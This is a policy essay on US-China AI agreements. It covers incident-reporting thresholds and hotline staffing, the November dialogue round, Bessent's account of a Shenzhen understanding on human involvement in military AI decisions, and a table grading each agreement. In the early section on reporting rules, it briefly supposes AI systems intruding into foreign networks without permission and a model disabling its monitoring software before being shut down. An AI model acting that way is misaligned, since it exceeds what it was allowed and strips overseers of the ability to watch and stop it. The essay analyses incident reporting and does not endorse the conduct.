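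A usable threshold might require each government to report any case in which an AI system developed or run on its territory had entered a computer network in the other country without permission, within 24 hours of learning about it. This would leave out a great deal, including the Australian case, but the victim would hold some of the evidence. If a Chinese power company found an intruder in its network and traced it to an American laboratory, and the US government had not reported it, Chinese officials would have grounds to suspect that the United States had broken the agreement.

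They could not be sure of it. Intrusions are difficult to trace, and many victims never notice them. The American government might also say, truthfully, that the laboratory hadn't told it. The rule would therefore also have to require each country to make its companies report such incidents to the government by a deadline. Otherwise, a government could avoid its duty to report by not asking companies about incidents.

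The rule would also leave out incidents that stayed inside one laboratory, such as a model disabling its monitoring software before an engineer shut the model down. The two governments might still want to share such cases as a courtesy, since either could have the same problem the following month.

### Who picks up the telephone

Staffing is the next difficulty, and the direct telephone link that the two defence ministries have had since 2008 offers some experience of it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a suspected Chinese spy balloon, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China declined. The equipment worked, but according to Carla Freeman, the officials were waiting for their leaders to decide.

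One can object that the balloon incident was a poor test, because the Americans had just shot down China's balloon and answering the call would have meant listening to a complaint. If the call were about an AI accident, the caller would be the one at fault, so the other side would have good reason to answer.

That difference only shifts the problem to the side making the call. A Chinese duty officer who learned that a Chinese model was loose in an American network would have to volunteer an embarrassing fact to a rival, and would be even less likely to do so without permission from senior leaders. American officials would also have reasons to wait, because the company's lawyers would object and the call would reveal to China which American model could break into which systems.

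An AI program can do a lot of damage in the days leaders might take to decide. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Washington and Beijing have not agreed which incidents deserve a warning or what to do after one. One side could therefore misread a technical fault as an attack.

The governments could reduce the delay by agreeing on the first message in advance. It might contain only the time, the kind of system affected, and a statement that the sender was investigating. Both governments' duty officers would have standing permission to send and acknowledge it, without having to admit fault or explain anything. Each office would need someone on shift who could read a technical report, which a treasury or trade ministry does not normally have overnight.

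The two governments could also hold unannounced drills, in which one reports an invented incident and the other has an hour to send back a sensible answer. A test call shows that the line works, but a drill would show whether the people at the other end had any authority. Three failures in a row would be a useful warning before a real emergency. Officials who passed the drills might still freeze in a real emergency, because a real accident would be embarrassing.

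A government could launch a deliberate cyberattack and then call to say it was an accident. The recipient could not tell from the call whether this was true, and might hold back its defences while the attack continued. An agreed follow-up to the call would make this kind of lie harder. The sender might have to provide a technical account within a week, including records of what the AI model had been told to do and what it did. The recipient could compare these with the traces in its own network and put questions to a named office.

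The sender would resist revealing much about the model. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these. Unresolved cases could go to the next meeting of the dialogue, much as the American and Soviet navies took their complaints to an annual review. The two governments announced the dialogue and the channel in the same paragraph, but they have not said that the dialogue will examine what comes through the channel.

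### Whether the November round met

As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange due that month. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, and AI came up. There is no public sign that the dialogue itself held a round in November.

Either government could nonetheless claim to have kept the promise, because both texts refer only to the next "exchange" and the presidents did exchange views on AI in November. A promise to hold a meeting of named officials, with an agenda, would not have allowed that claim. The public record doesn't show whether the two sides missed their first deadline, met it in private, or counted the summit as the exchange.

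The presidents' own exchange lacked detail. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a second-hand account of the interview. On the same day, he told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent.

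### The Shenzhen understanding

After returning home, Bessent told the television channel CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions. He called this one of the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes his remarks.

Bessent described the agreement in three ways during one interview:

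- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These versions would treat a ship's defensive gun differently. Some warships carry guns that can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. If AI controlled such a gun, it would break the first version every time it fired without a sailor's approval. The third version would allow it, since shooting down one missile is not a major operation, and the second probably would too. The first version would also be stricter than the Pentagon's existing rule, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over conventional weapons.

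Bessent's account is much broader than the Lima sentence because it covers conventional forces as well as nuclear ones, but its requirement is weaker. The Lima sentence was about human control of a decision, while Bessent's account only requires humans to be "involved". An officer who read a plan and pressed a button would be involved, though a program had chosen the target, the weapon and the moment. Bessent's first version even assumes that the AI makes the decision.

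It is unclear whether Xi would recognise any of the three. China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. It does not mention military decisions, and it presents the remark as Xi's appeal rather than an agreement between the two men. Beijing has not publicly confirmed the understanding. The White House does not seem to have published a text of it either, so the remaining evidence is a cabinet member's recollection on television, which is weaker than a readout would have been.

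The only text both governments issued in Shenzhen was the three-way peace declaration with Putin. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives it in full. Its four points cover the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, and never mention AI. The three presidents could have added the Lima sentence to the point on nuclear war, which would have bound Russia to the same words even though it had resisted similar language elsewhere. None of the three governments has said why the sentence was left out. They may not have discussed it, or Putin may have objected.

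Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately. Xi had endorsed human control in Lima and again in Washington, and China's white paper had extended the idea to other weapons, so he had little reason to disagree with Trump in private. But American officials would have to show that the arrangement existed before they could hold China to it. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

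### What is new since 2024

The tests of a defined obligation, an observable breach and a procedure for doubts give a mixed result for 2026.

| Agreement | Defined obligation? | Observable breach? | Procedure for doubts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Partly: one exchange in or by November | Partly: outsiders can see a missed month, but "exchange" is vague | None announced |
| Incident channel (September) | To set up a channel, but no published duty to use it | Sometimes, if a victim finds an intrusion that nobody reported | None announced |
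| Humans in military decisions (November) | No agreed text | No | None announced |
| Nuclear-risk dialogue with Russia (November) | To hold a dialogue, with no date | No, because it is never late | None announced |

The dialogue now has a month attached to it, and both governments' published texts now promise a channel, which American officials were still exploring in May. Senior ministers now lead the talks, and both governments say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, though they disagree on what to call the technology. Xinhua also reports that the two countries will draw up an "action plan" for their relationship, which could in principle include the timetable that Woodside lacked.

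The rest largely repeats the Biden years. The presidents have again promised to talk about AI and again endorsed human control without defining it, and an American official has again described a promise in broader terms than China has. None of the new agreements lets either country inspect anything in the other. Lonergan's argument for judging such steps as confidence-building measures fits these agreements better than the earlier statements, because a working channel could prevent a misunderstanding even though it verified nothing. By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was operating.

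Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as unfinished business.
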